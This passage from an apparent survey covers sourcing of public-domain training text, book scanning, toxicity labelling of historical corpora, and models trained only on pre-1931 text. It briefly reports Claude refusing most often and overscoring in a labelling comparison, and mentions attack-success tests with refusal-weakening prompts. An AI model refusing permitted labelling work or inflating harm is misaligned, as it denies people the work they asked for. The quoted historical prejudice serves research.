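| Common Pile | June 2025 | 8 TB | English papers, patents, court decisions, books, code | The team's review of each source |
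| Institutional Books 1.0 | June 2025 | 983,004 volumes, 242 billion tokens | Harvard Library books, mostly from 1820 to 1920 | HathiTrust's database |
| German Commons | October 2025 | 154.56 billion tokens | Historical German newspapers and books | The providers' stated licences |
| Institutional Newspapers | August 2026 | 1,473,635 scans, 16.3 billion tokens | Boston Public Library newspapers | Publication by 1930 |

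The token counts are only roughly comparable because they depend on the tokenizer. Harvard's full collection comes to 248 billion tokens with one model's tokenizer and 312 billion with another's. The German Commons count is based on GPT-2's tokenizer, which was designed for English and tends to break German words into many pieces. The collections also overlap, so adding their sizes would count some books twice.

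### How a rights check fails

The collections are too large to check by hand, so all five projects rely on dates and licence labels recorded by others. If even half a percent of HathiTrust's decisions on the Harvard volumes were wrong, the collection would include almost 5,000 books still under copyright.

Dates are a common source of error. About a third of the records for Harvard's collection have no usable year of publication. Some give only a century, as in "18uu". For a periodical, the record usually gives the years in which the whole series ran, so a program that relied on the first year could date a 1950 volume of a journal to 1890 and wrongly accept it as public-domain. Cargnelutti and colleagues left such dates out of their statistics on the Harvard books.

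One volume can also contain texts with different copyright statuses. Suppose a publisher reissued *Jane Eyre* in 1985 with a critic's new introduction. A check based on the author's death in 1855 would accept the entire book, including the copyrighted introduction, while a check based on the publication date would reject the entire book, including the public-domain novel. Labels for forewords, like those in the 2026 version of Harvard's books, could help a developer keep the novel and drop the introduction. Quotations cause a similar problem that is harder to solve. Kandpal and colleagues warn that a public-domain government report may quote a copyrighted book.

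False licence claims are another danger. Someone can upload a copyrighted lecture they don't own to a video site and label it CC BY, which researchers call licence laundering. A program that reads the label can't detect that the claim is false, and each later dataset that copies the label makes the claim look more official.

Institutional Books includes works whose status is "public domain in the United States", but some of them may still be protected in Europe, as 18 Project Gutenberg ebooks were in Germany. Harvard also released the dataset in 2025 for noncommercial use only, and users had to accept this term before downloading it. The dataset therefore does not meet the Common Pile's definition of open, even though most of its books are out of copyright.

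### Printed books bought for scanning

Companies that want newer books can buy print copies, scan them and destroy the originals, which the Anthropic ruling also left open. Anthropic had already bought millions of used books in an effort called Project Panama. According to Literary Hub, it cut them with a hydraulic machine, scanned the loose pages and had a recycling company collect the remains. Cutting off the binding makes scanning faster and cheaper. Toohey (2026), in *Old books are now prime AI training data*, reports that the judge allowed the scanning because Anthropic had destroyed the paper originals.

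In July 2026 the news site 404 Media reported in *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* that ISBNdb, a company with a large database of books, was advertising printed books to AI developers as a source of text free of machine-written material. Its website offered scans of between 1,000 and 1 million books, with strict secrecy. According to a follow-up by 404 Media, ISBNdb withdrew the offer nine days later and said that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that the page had only been a test of market interest. Some summaries of the first report still describe the service as real.

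The evidence about Amazon is stronger. A bookseller who had received a bulk order for about 1,000 books agreed to hide an Apple tracking device in one of them, and 404 Media traced it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas (*We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, August 2026). Employees there said their job was to cut the bindings off books and scan the pages. Amazon replied that it buys books through commercial channels to improve its products and services. According to NDTV Profit's *Hidden Tracker 'Reveals' Amazon Mass-Scans, Shred Books Just To Feed AI*, the company did not answer questions about why it cuts the books or how many sites do so. The tracker shows where one order went, but the claim that the scans are for AI training depends mostly on the workers' accounts.

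Booksellers had noticed the demand earlier. One told 404 Media that his sales had risen since April from about 20 books a week to hundreds, and that the buyers didn't seem to care about the price. The orders covered unrelated subjects. In a passage FlowingData quotes from the Amazon investigation, a bookseller suspected that the buyers were working through the list of ISBNs, the serial numbers on modern books, because the large orders never included very rare books without one.

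If that's right, the buyers are not mainly looking for public-domain literature. Publishers began using ISBNs around 1970, so most books that have one are still under copyright. The "rare" books in these reports are often just obscure, such as titles in less common languages. This also fits Anthropic's statement to Fortune that none of its programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books. Shredding a common paperback loses little, but if a company shreds a book that had a small print run in a minor language, its private scan could become one of the few surviving copies.

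### Oxford's texts and OpenAI

Some material exists only in libraries, so developers have to ask for it. In March 2025 the University of Oxford announced a partnership with OpenAI. *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*, from the Bodleian, Oxford's main library, describes a pilot project to digitise public-domain works that had not been available online, including 3,500 dissertations from 1498 to 1884. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI gave $50 million that year to a group of research institutions that included the Bodleian.

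In September 2026 the Guardian reported on internal university documents about the project. One, quoted in The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026), stated that OpenAI had used the digitised material "to populate the OpenAI training set". ITHome's *英国第二大图书馆：牛津大学博德利图书馆藏书被曝用于 OpenAI 模型训练*, a detailed summary of the Guardian's report, says the original announcement had not mentioned this use. Staff had raised concerns about the university's reputation and AI's energy use. Oxford denied hiding anything and said staff had always acknowledged the training use. It described the material as limited in quantity and out of copyright, and said OpenAI's rights to it were not exclusive. The library plans to put the scans online in the coming months.

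ITHome reports that the Bodleian had supplied 125,000 scanned pages of dissertations by June 2025. It dates them to the 19th and 20th centuries, which conflicts with the range in Oxford's announcement. The project also covered about 10,000 ballads from 16th-century broadsides, which were cheap printed sheets sold in the street. If the dissertations have as much text per page as Harvard's books, they contain about 80 million tokens, which is negligible for a commercial model, but they are valuable because no web crawl could have contained them.

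Staff also discussed digitising the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin's laboratory notebooks on penicillin. Hodgkin died in 1994, so under the life-plus-70 rule her writings would normally stay in copyright until the end of 2064. The university would need the rights holder's permission before it could give OpenAI the notebooks on the same terms as out-of-copyright works such as Tudor ballads.

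## Finding harmful content in historical texts

Common Corpus contains about 886 billion tokens of old books and periodicals, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. PleIAs, which built the corpus, wanted to reduce the prejudice in it without discarding much of the text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's method and reprints many old passages as examples of this prejudice.

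Several of these passages present prejudice as fact. One author infers from women's narrow shoulders and small feet that nature made them to depend on a husband. An article about Alaska calls most of the Jesuit missionaries there parasites. A piece about the Osage, a Native American people, treats marriage with them as diluting white society. Old newspapers also described violence in detail, including how a man cut his mother's throat. Obsolete medicine is a separate problem, since an advertisement for a useless cough remedy may contain no prejudice or violence.

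### Why web classifiers misjudge old text

Arnett and colleagues first tried a public toxicity classifier trained on modern web text. It gave the report of the mother's murder a score of 0.99 out of 1, which is understandable, but it gave the same score to Bible verses about which meat the Israelites may eat, perhaps because the English is archaic. A French description of church bells scored 0.97.

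Capital letters probably contributed to the bells' score. In online comments they often signal shouting, but old inscriptions and headlines use them routinely. OCR errors had also turned the accented letters into odd symbols that rarely occur in web text. The paper cites a 2023 study by Borenstein and colleagues, which found that OCR errors make toxicity classification less accurate. OCR errors can also hide abuse, because a classifier may not recognize a slur with one misread letter.

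Other mistakes come from single words. In one set of old newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal. The classifier also reacted to "fear", "hate", "strike" and "army" on a page that combined advice on discipline at work with a notice about the census.

These examples are persuasive, but the paper does not report how often the web classifier was wrong or compare it with PleIAs's own classifier on the same passages.

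### Two million labelled passages

To get labelled examples for training a classifier for old text, PleIAs took passages from 13 parts of Common Corpus in nine languages. It took 250,000 each from American newspapers, American books, French newspapers and French books, 200,000 from the Italian part, and 100,000 from each of the eight parts in German, Spanish, Polish, Portuguese, Dutch and Latin. A language model called OCRonos first corrected the OCR errors.

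Each passage gets a score from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. The scores have roughly these meanings:

- **0:** the passage has no such content, or describes a prejudice or violent act objectively.
- **1:** it implies a prejudice or hints at violence.
- **2:** it states a prejudice clearly, without much aggression and without urging others to share it.
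- **3:** it promotes hatred, calls for violence, or argues persuasively for a stereotype.

The scale is meant to measure the ideas in a passage, so annotators ignored slurs. This is almost the reverse of PG-19's method, which removes slurs and keeps the ideas.

People scored only a few passages, as a standard for choosing a language model to label the rest. The paper gives the number as 15 but prints 17, all from American newspapers. Some of the scores are debatable. A column that recommends jumping rope to women who want to stay slim got a 3 for gender. A report of four drunk Native American men fighting in a grocery store got a 0 for prejudice about origin in one place and a 2 in another. The explanation printed for three other passages discusses an outdated word for a Chinese man that does not appear in them, evidently because someone copied the explanation from another entry.

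The team compared these scores with those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3.1. Claude refused most often and tended to score too high, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Adding scored examples to the prompt raised the scores but didn't bring them closer to the human ones. The researchers chose Llama because it agreed well with people and because anyone can download it and repeat the labelling.

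The paper prints full comparisons for only two passages. With no examples in the prompt, Llama matched the human scores exactly on an article about labour in the American South. On the passage about a grocery fight, it gave 3 for race, 3 for origin and 2 for violence, where people had given 0, 2 and 0. The team later merged the race and origin categories. Even if Llama had matched people on all 15 passages, its true rate of disagreement could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. There is no published human check for the other eight languages.

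### What Llama's labels contain

Llama then scored all 2 million passages, and its explanations show that it misread some of them. One author demands that the state free nuns who want to leave their convents, and warns readers never to trust a priest. Llama gave the passage a 3 for gender and described it as being about women leaving prison, apparently misled by the word "inmate". Its explanation did not mention the author's hostility to Catholics. Another passage, about women's votes in Utah, calls non-Mormons "Gentiles", the ordinary local term. Llama treated the word as an insult and gave the passage a 3 for religion.

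Some of the supposedly historical text is clearly modern. One of the two printed examples of text scored 3 for violence describes terrorists in New York whose leader was radicalised online and recruits on social media. The other is an oath to exterminate Protestants, a well-known forgery that anti-Catholic writers attributed to the Jesuits. The oath stops partway through and is followed by a chatbot's refusal to continue. The two examples for disability also read like modern writing.

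The most likely explanation is the OCR correction. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that OCRonos can rewrite badly damaged text. If that happened here, the correction program generated some of the abuse that the classifier was later trained to detect. This matters most for disability, because the training data has only 325 passages scored 3 on that dimension.

Violence was the most common problem in every part of the collection. On each of the other dimensions, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0. No source had more than about 3% of its passages score a 3. American newspapers, American books, French books and the Italian texts had the highest scores, mainly because many of their passages got a 1 for violence. Books scored higher than newspapers for religious prejudice, perhaps because more of them discuss religion. All the models the team tried readily flagged any description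 of violence, so differences between sources may partly reflect how much each source covers crime and war.

### How Celadon works

Labelling 100,000 passages with Llama took 205 minutes on one graphics processor. PleIAs therefore used Llama's labels to train Celadon, a much smaller classifier that labels the same number of passages in five minutes.

The two papers give different figures for how much data Celadon was trained on. Langlais and colleagues give 2 million passages, but that is the size of the whole labelled collection. The company's download page, PleIAs' *Toxic Commons* (2024), lists the collection at 1.96 million. Most passages scored 0 on everything, and the team discarded many of these until clean passages no longer outnumbered flagged ones. It trained Celadon on 640,808 of the remaining passages and set aside about 133,000 each for validation and the final test. If half of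 these roughly 907,000 passages were flagged, Llama had flagged about 23% of the full collection.

Celadon has one shared network that processes the passage and five small output layers, one for each dimension. For a passage whose correct score is s, the training loss on one dimension is

loss = −wₛ · log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that Celadon gives to the correct score. The weight w is supposed to compensate for some scores being much rarer than others:

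wᵢ = 4 · log(1 + Eᵢ) / Σₖ log(1 + Eₖ)

Eᵢ counts the passages that should have received score i but didn't, plus those that received it wrongly. But this formula does little to help the rare scores. With the published test errors for race, it gives a weight of 1.07 to score 0 and 0.92 to score 3, because score 0, the common one, has the most mistakes in absolute terms.

The next table compares Celadon's accuracy with that of a classifier that always predicts 0. The last column gives the share of passages scored 3 by Llama that Celadon scored 0.

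| Dimension | Celadon's accuracy | Always answering 0 | Worst passages scored 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race or origin | 95.1% | 92.0% | 21% |
| Gender or sexuality | 95.5% | 93.3% | 11% |
| Religion | 93.1% | 89.9% | 12% |
| Disability | 98.5% | 98.0% | 24% |
| Violence | 79.9% | 62.6% | 4% |

Arnett and colleagues point out that the high accuracy figures are misleading. They prefer a weighted accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers across the four possible scores and ranges from 70% to 75%. Celadon's mistakes on violence are mostly off by one point, but on race it completely misses 544 of the 2,565 worst passages, more than it scores just one point too low.

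As with HarmFormer, these figures measure only agreement with the model that supplied the labels, here Llama. The test set also has a higher share of flagged passages than the corpus, so more of Celadon's flags would be false alarms in actual use.

### Keep, warn or rewrite

Deleting every flagged passage would be wasteful, because there is much less public-domain text than web text. Instead, PleIAs adds up the five scores and applies one of three treatments:

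- **Keep the passage unchanged** if the total is 3 or less and no single score is 3.
- **Add a content warning** if the total is 4 to 6, or if a single score of 3 makes up the whole total.
- **Rewrite the passage** if the total is 7 or more.

An invented news item from the 1890s might read: "The Italians on Water Street are good-natured but, like all their race, averse to steady work. Two of them quarrelled over cards on Sunday, and one suffered a cut hand." The stereotype is explicit but not aggressive, so it scores a 2. A careful reader might give the quarrel a 0 for violence, but Llama would probably give it a 1. The table shows what happens to this item, two harsher versions of it, and a much more hostile editorial.

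| Passage | Race or origin | Religion | Gender | Violence | Total | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The news item | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Keep |
| With a remark that their faith makes them ignorant | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Warning |
| With a further remark that their women are fit only for laundry | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Rewrite |
| An editorial urging readers to drive all Italians out of town by force | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | Warning |

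The editorial is by far the worst of the four, but it gets milder treatment than a news item with three sneering remarks. Because the scores are added together, hatred of one group can't total more than 6, even with a call for violence. Also rewriting any passage with two scores of 3 would fix this case. The team chose lenient thresholds because both Llama and Celadon may overestimate harm and because it considered overcorrection almost as damaging as undercorrection.

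Llama writes the content warnings, usually giving ethical, legal or cultural reasons why the text may be harmful. If it finds nothing wrong, it writes a statement to that effect, which the team keeps with the passage. According to the paper, Llama does not receive the dimensions Celadon flagged, so that its assessment is independent. But according to the printed prompt, this information will come with the text.

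The warnings are similar in purpose to the tags that Korbak and colleagues placed before toxic sentences. Those tags had only two values, and Korbak and colleagues tested them and found an effect. A model trained on the warnings might also learn to produce toxic text with a polite warning attached.

### What rewriting does to history

For the worst passages, Llama has to remove the prejudice while keeping as much of the original style and content as possible. The paper's examples show how hard this is. The article about labour in the American South criticised white people there for thinking manual work a disgrace and leaving it all to Black people. The rewritten version calls the white people "wealthy landowners" or "idle individuals" and the Black people "laborers", which turns an article about race into one about class.

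In the other example, a newspaper discussed a Black candidate for Congress who accused a rival's supporters of stealing his votes. Llama replaced "stole" with "mishandled", which makes an accusation of election fraud sound like a clerical error and does nothing to remove prejudice.

The team's own thresholds did not call for rewriting either passage. The article on labour has a total human score of 2, so it would stay unchanged, and the one on the election has a single 3, so it would only get a warning. Still, the two passages show that rewriting can add a false account in convincing period style where deletion would only leave a gap, and a model has no way to distinguish that account from a genuine source.

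It is also unclear whether any of this makes a model less prejudiced. Arnett and colleagues did not train a language model on the treated text or report how many documents got a warning or a rewrite. PleIAs trained two small models on Common Corpus, but the main evaluation tests grammar, story endings and simple reasoning about cause and effect. Testing the treatments would require at least four models, one each trained on the original text, the text with warnings, the text with rewrites and the text with the same passages deleted.

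### The case for leaving the text alone

Libraries usually keep offensive material and warn readers about it. Cargnelutti and colleagues followed this practice when they released Boston Public Library's newspapers. A notice says that the collection contains racism, sexism and colonial attitudes, and that the papers stay in their original form to preserve their context and support research. It also warns about offensive language in the library's catalogue records, some of which are decades old or copy the original publisher's wording.

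The team also searched the newspapers for terms from published lists about race, ethnicity, immigration and citizenship. The search works much like a blocklist, except that the team doesn't remove text that matches. The matches help historians find relevant articles, but the team warns against using them to judge what a passage means.

This approach preserves the original wording, which researchers need to study how newspapers justified segregation, and which a model needs to help them. The early filtering experiments also suggest that a model trained on less abuse becomes worse at recognising it. And if a library alters its sources, it can't easily undo the damage once other people have copied the altered versions.

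But a notice on a download page is written for people, and a model may never be trained on it, because training programs usually split the newspapers into pieces and mix them with other text. Langlais and colleagues argue that models trained on such texts would reproduce and spread their harmful language. Arnett and colleagues add that the developer of an openly released model has to rely more on its training data, because users can remove later safeguards.

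A library could reconcile these positions by publishing the original text with Celadon's scores and letting each developer decide what to leave out. This would suit both historians and cautious developers if the scores are accurate enough to be useful. Rewriting could also be optional if the original always stayed available beside the new version.

### Old remedies with a clean score

One passage that people scored for PleIAs contains an advertisement for Chamberlain's Cough Remedy. It promises that a dose at the first sign of croup, a childhood illness that can block the airway, will "prevent all danger". The passage got a 0 on every dimension, which is correct under the scale's rules because the advertisement contains no insults or descriptions of violence. But a parent who believed it might not call a doctor for a child struggling to breathe.

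In another of these passages, a witness describes giving a sick woman tea made from squaw weed, a name for several ragworts that can damage the liver. The passage's only score above 0 was for violence, because someone later finds a child lying in the yard. A medical manual from the 1840s that recommends calomel, a compound of mercury, for children would probably also get a 0 for that advice. Its tone is professional, so a quality filter might even score it higher than the newspaper.

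There could be a lot of such text, because advertisements make up about a third of the text in the Boston newspapers and makers of patent medicines advertised heavily in that period. The library warns in a notice that some of the content is inaccurate, but the notice can't be used to identify the inaccurate passages.

A classifier for obsolete medical advice would have to detect conflicts with current medicine and distinguish recommendations from historical accounts of them. Removing all medical texts would be simpler, but it would delete the history of vaccination along with the obsolete remedies. Labeling each document with its year of publication is probably a better first step, because a model could then learn to associate a claim about mercury with the medicine of 1845. This only works if the corpus also contains newer medical writing that contradicts the old remedies.

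## Models trained only on public-domain or openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile to find out whether developers need unlicensed text at all. Other researchers train only on old text because they want a model that knows nothing about events after a certain year. They have to filter a huge subject out of the corpus, everything that happened later, and can check fairly easily whether they succeeded.

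### Comma v0.1

Before training its Comma v0.1 models, the Common Pile team removed documents full of OCR errors from its corpus and filtered the text with the toxicity classifiers from the first Dolma corpus. The team's comparisons don't isolate the effect of this safety filter.

The team trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each of seven collections. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three other open collections, including Common Corpus, on every test. Common Corpus has much less English text, which probably lowered its model's scores. The FineWeb model did best on most tests, but the Common Pile model came first on MMLU, which consists of exam questions in many subjects, and on ARC, a set of school science questions.

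It did clearly worse than the web-trained models on tests of everyday common sense. In one such test, HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, often of an ordinary activity. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on training text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports. People rarely publish such pages under an open licence, whereas patents and many scientific papers are free to use. Choosing text by licence rather than subject therefore still changed what the model was good at.

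The full-size models have 7 billion parameters. The one trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training length, such as the first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was far ahead on writing computer code but behind on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The one trained on 2 trillion tokens was roughly level with Llama 2 and did especially well on MMLU and code. The team trained it by running through the same mixture about twice, which meant up to 16 passes over some sources, so a better mixture might have improved its results.

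These rival models all date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. The Common Pile can't supply nearly that much text without extreme repetition, so Comma's results don't show that open text is enough for a current commercial model.

### talkie and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest historical model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, or 20 tokens per parameter. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose that cutoff date because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

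The team also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, using the same architecture and amount of computation as talkie. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Some of the test questions were about discoveries made after 1930, the date of talkie's newest source, such as the structure of DNA. When the team removed these questions, the gap shrank by roughly half.

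Levine and colleagues suspect that bad OCR and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. Modern phrasing could also contribute. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested this on HellaSwag with TypewriterLM, their model trained mostly on Harvard's old books. They kept questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude rewrite some of them in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while GPT-2 XL's, a web-trained model from 2019, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. But talkie's score rose only from 51.2% to 52.3%, so phrasing probably accounts for little of its gap, at least on this kind of question.

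### The cost of bad OCR

The evidence on OCR is stronger. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and averaged the results over 63 tests. Ordinary OCR text gave a "learning efficiency" of 30%, with human transcription set at 100%. Cleaning the OCR text with regular expressions, which are search patterns used here to find and delete common junk text, raised this to about 70%.

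The report doesn't define learning efficiency precisely. If it means the computation a model needs to reach the same result, raw OCR text requires more than three times as much as human transcription, and cleaned OCR text about one and a half times as much. Differences of that size could explain a good part of talkie's remaining gap, since FineWeb's text didn't come from scans.

The results of this experiment favour proofread text such as Project Gutenberg's books, but the whole library would supply only about 2% of the tokens talkie used. The talkie team used conventional OCR because programs based on language models inserted modern facts into old documents. It is building its own OCR system for historical text.

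### Removing everything after 1930

Filtering by catalogue date isn't enough to keep later text out, because the date may be wrong or an old book may have a new introduction. The talkie team therefore trained a classifier that looks for anachronisms in each document's n-grams (short sequences of consecutive words). The phrase "World War II" in a book catalogued as 1910, for example, is a clear sign that the book is misdated or contains later text.

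The team gives no error rates for this filter. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a similar one in much more detail. Kocur used it to clean a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, and trained models with up to 349 million parameters on that corpus. Words such as "gestapo" were enough to exclude a document. Less reliable words, such as the Polish word for "computer", counted only if the document's spelling also looked modern.

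Many apparently safe signs turned out to be false alarms. Stalin was a surname in the Polish press in 1914, a loan from 1908 was due for repayment by 1968, and OCR had turned the year 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia. The filter also missed things. One library dates a translation by the original work, so 90 later texts, mostly modern translations, got through. Kocur puts the known remainder of later text at 0.04% to 0.38% of the corpus. (*Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, takes another route and has a language model date texts from bibliographic information.)

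The talkie filter leaked too. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of his laws, two with the wrong year. (The report attributes this leak to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another.) The larger model could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

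Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, which was meant to contain no information from after 1913. The leaks concerned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both came from periodicals in Harvard's collection that were catalogued by the year their series began.

### How much the leaks matter

To measure leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. A modern language model judged the answers, counting any that added something correct to the description in the question, even if the year was wrong. The table also shows each base model's accuracy on the easier ARC questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

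| Model | Parameters | Text up to | ARC-Easy | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 33.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

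For talkie, 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025. It didn't give the right year for any of them, compared with 34.5% of the earlier events. By this measure the filter worked well, despite the answer about Roosevelt.

The low figures for the small models are much weaker evidence of a clean corpus. TimeCapsuleLLM recalls almost nothing from its own period, so it would show hardly any leaks even if its corpus were full of modern books. It does still produce the phrase "Digitized by Google", as Luo and colleagues note. Testing a filter on a small model to save money can be misleading, because a larger model trained on the same text may recall what the small one didn't.

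Another test measures how much a text surprises the model:

bits per byte = −ln p(text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times. A higher score means the text was less predictable to the model. The scores rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Kocur's version has a better control. The largest Polish model needed 0.89 bits per byte for words from its own period and 3.95 for later ones, while a modern Polish model needed 1.39 and 1.26. Some of the later words were ones the filter had searched for, so Kocur repeated the test with 14 others, including "penicillin", "radar" and "helicopter", and got 4.00. So removing documents by a limited list of signs also removed vocabulary that wasn't on the list. But a test based on surprising words can miss a new idea expressed in old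 ones. The phrase "Second World War" scored only 0.73, because each of its words was common in 1900.

Text from after a cutoff date is probably about the easiest material to filter out, because most documents are dated and later events tend to bring new names. A developer who wants to remove part of virology has much less clear criteria, because the relevant documents share most of their vocabulary with harmless biology. If the historical models are a guide, good filtering can remove most detailed knowledge of a subject but leave some prominent facts. Whether that is good enough depends on what someone could do with those facts.

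A model can still generate false answers about subjects missing from its training data. Kocur's model dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. For the year Poland joined the European Union, it gave 1669, apparently a reference to a union between royal houses.

A user can also put missing knowledge into the prompt. Levine and colleagues showed their historical models some functions in Python, a programming language invented about 60 years after talkie's cutoff, and asked for new ones. The models occasionally wrote a correct function within 100 attempts. The correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example, such as changing a plus to a minus to decode a cipher. The historical models did far worse than the web-trained models, but larger historical models did slightly better than smaller ones.

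### The modern models behind the old voices

To make a chat version of talkie, the team first trained the base model on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. The team then had talkie answer new prompts and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well the answers followed instructions. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team trained talkie on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

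Levine and colleagues admit that this makes the chat version less authentic. The same kind of training left an earlier version writing in the numbered lists of modern web articles. In *Introducing talkie*, a blog post about the release, Willison (2026) counts the base model, but not the chat model, as trained entirely on out-of-copyright text.

Mr. Chatterbox, Trip Venturella's small model of Victorian English, also learned to chat from conversations written by modern models, according to Willison. In the test of historical events, it gave one fully correct answer about its own period. Luo and colleagues tried harder to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM. Every word of a training answer had to come from the old passage it was based on, except for a short list of words like "the" and "this". However, Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples.

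Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models built by a group of economic historians and trained on 80 billion tokens. The training data for each version ends at a different date between 1913 and 1946, so a historian could compare a model trained only on text from before the First World War with one whose data covers the war.

The talkie team hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, and estimated that its corpus could grow to more than a trillion tokens. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still listed talkie's 13-billion-parameter version among the largest historical models.

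### What values the models express

Most reports of talkie's opinions are anecdotal. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes it as doubting that a second world war would come. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* describes a user's test in which it predicted one for 1936. A model's word choice is partly random, so one answer reveals little about how it usually answers.

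It also isn't clear what year these answers are meant to represent. In The Decoder's example, talkie describes steamships taking ten days to cross from London to New York in 2026, although fast liners needed only about five in 1930. David Duvenaud, one of its creators, said that talkie can't work out its own cutoff date. Consistent with this, *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade. Training on a century of undated text evidently doesn't teach a model to tell the decades apart very well.

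Levine and colleagues warn that talkie may offend people because it reflects the values of its sources, but they don't measure how often. Kocur attempted a count for the Polish model, giving it 2,577 openings from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group. The continuation named one in 320 cases (12.4%). A reader checked 32 of these by hand against a written definition and judged 3 prejudiced.

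If that rate held for all 320, about 1.2% of the continuations would be prejudiced, though with so few readings the true figure could easily be between 0.4% and 3%. The count covers only Kocur's own model, so it doesn't show whether a modern model would do better. Automated scoring would have allowed a larger sample, but when five modern language models applied the same definition to an earlier set of 301 continuations, their rates differed by a factor of 6.3. Arnett and colleagues had similar trouble using a web-trained toxicity classifier on old text.

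Prejudice is much easier to find with prompts likely to elicit it. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of Kocur's smaller models produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest one wrote what looked like a demographic study, with invented and contradictory numbers. These are single samples, but the second is more worrying because a toxicity filter may miss it due to its sober tone.

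To collect talkie's moral judgments for an experiment with 240 people, Yakura and colleagues turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences and had talkie complete each one many times. They discarded unclear or long-winded answers and favoured the position that came up most often. In the printed examples, talkie's completions describe interracial marriage as "unsuccessful" and both the death penalty for murder and spanking a child as justifiable. Many people today also support the death penalty for murder, so not every such answer is evidence of old values.

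After using talkie, participants in the experiment lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. A control group that used GPT-5.5 lowered its rating only from 5.54 to 5.39. This shows that talkie's answers can change how people see the past, which could happen even if the answers were inaccurate.

Yakura and colleagues used the chat version, so Claude's judgments may have shifted some of these answers. Luo and colleagues warn that modern social values can leak into a historical model just as modern facts can, and that the values are harder to detect. A cleaner test would give the same unfinished sentences to talkie's base model and its FineWeb twin, neither of which was post-trained. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the text's age from that of its genre, since talkie's corpus includes court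 decisions and patents, where people rarely discuss their children.

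## Does removing toxic text make a model safer? Experiments of 2025 and 2026

Developers who filter toxic text expect a model to be less likely to write what it has never been trained on. Critics reply that such a model can't recognise abuse or harmful requests well enough to avoid abuse or refuse the requests. Experiments from 2021 to 2023 gave both sides some support but tested models without modern post-training.

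From 2025, several teams therefore compared models after post-training. They usually measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with in a given test. In some tests, the model receives only the request. Others add text designed to weaken refusals, or first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples.

### From harmful pages to refusals

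The researchers behind *Safety Pretraining*, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, changed the pretraining text in several ways and measured the effect of each on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 with the two classifiers described earlier and kept the higher score. This catches more harmful pages but also causes more false alarms. (The abstract attributes the smaller classifier's 10,000 training labels to GPT-4, although a later passage calls them expert annotations.)

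A Llama model that the team tried as a scorer produced a strange false alarm. It gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses that jokingly called the sun a glowing ball that sends radiation at you. The stated reason was self-harm and radiation exposure. The team used a Qwen model instead.

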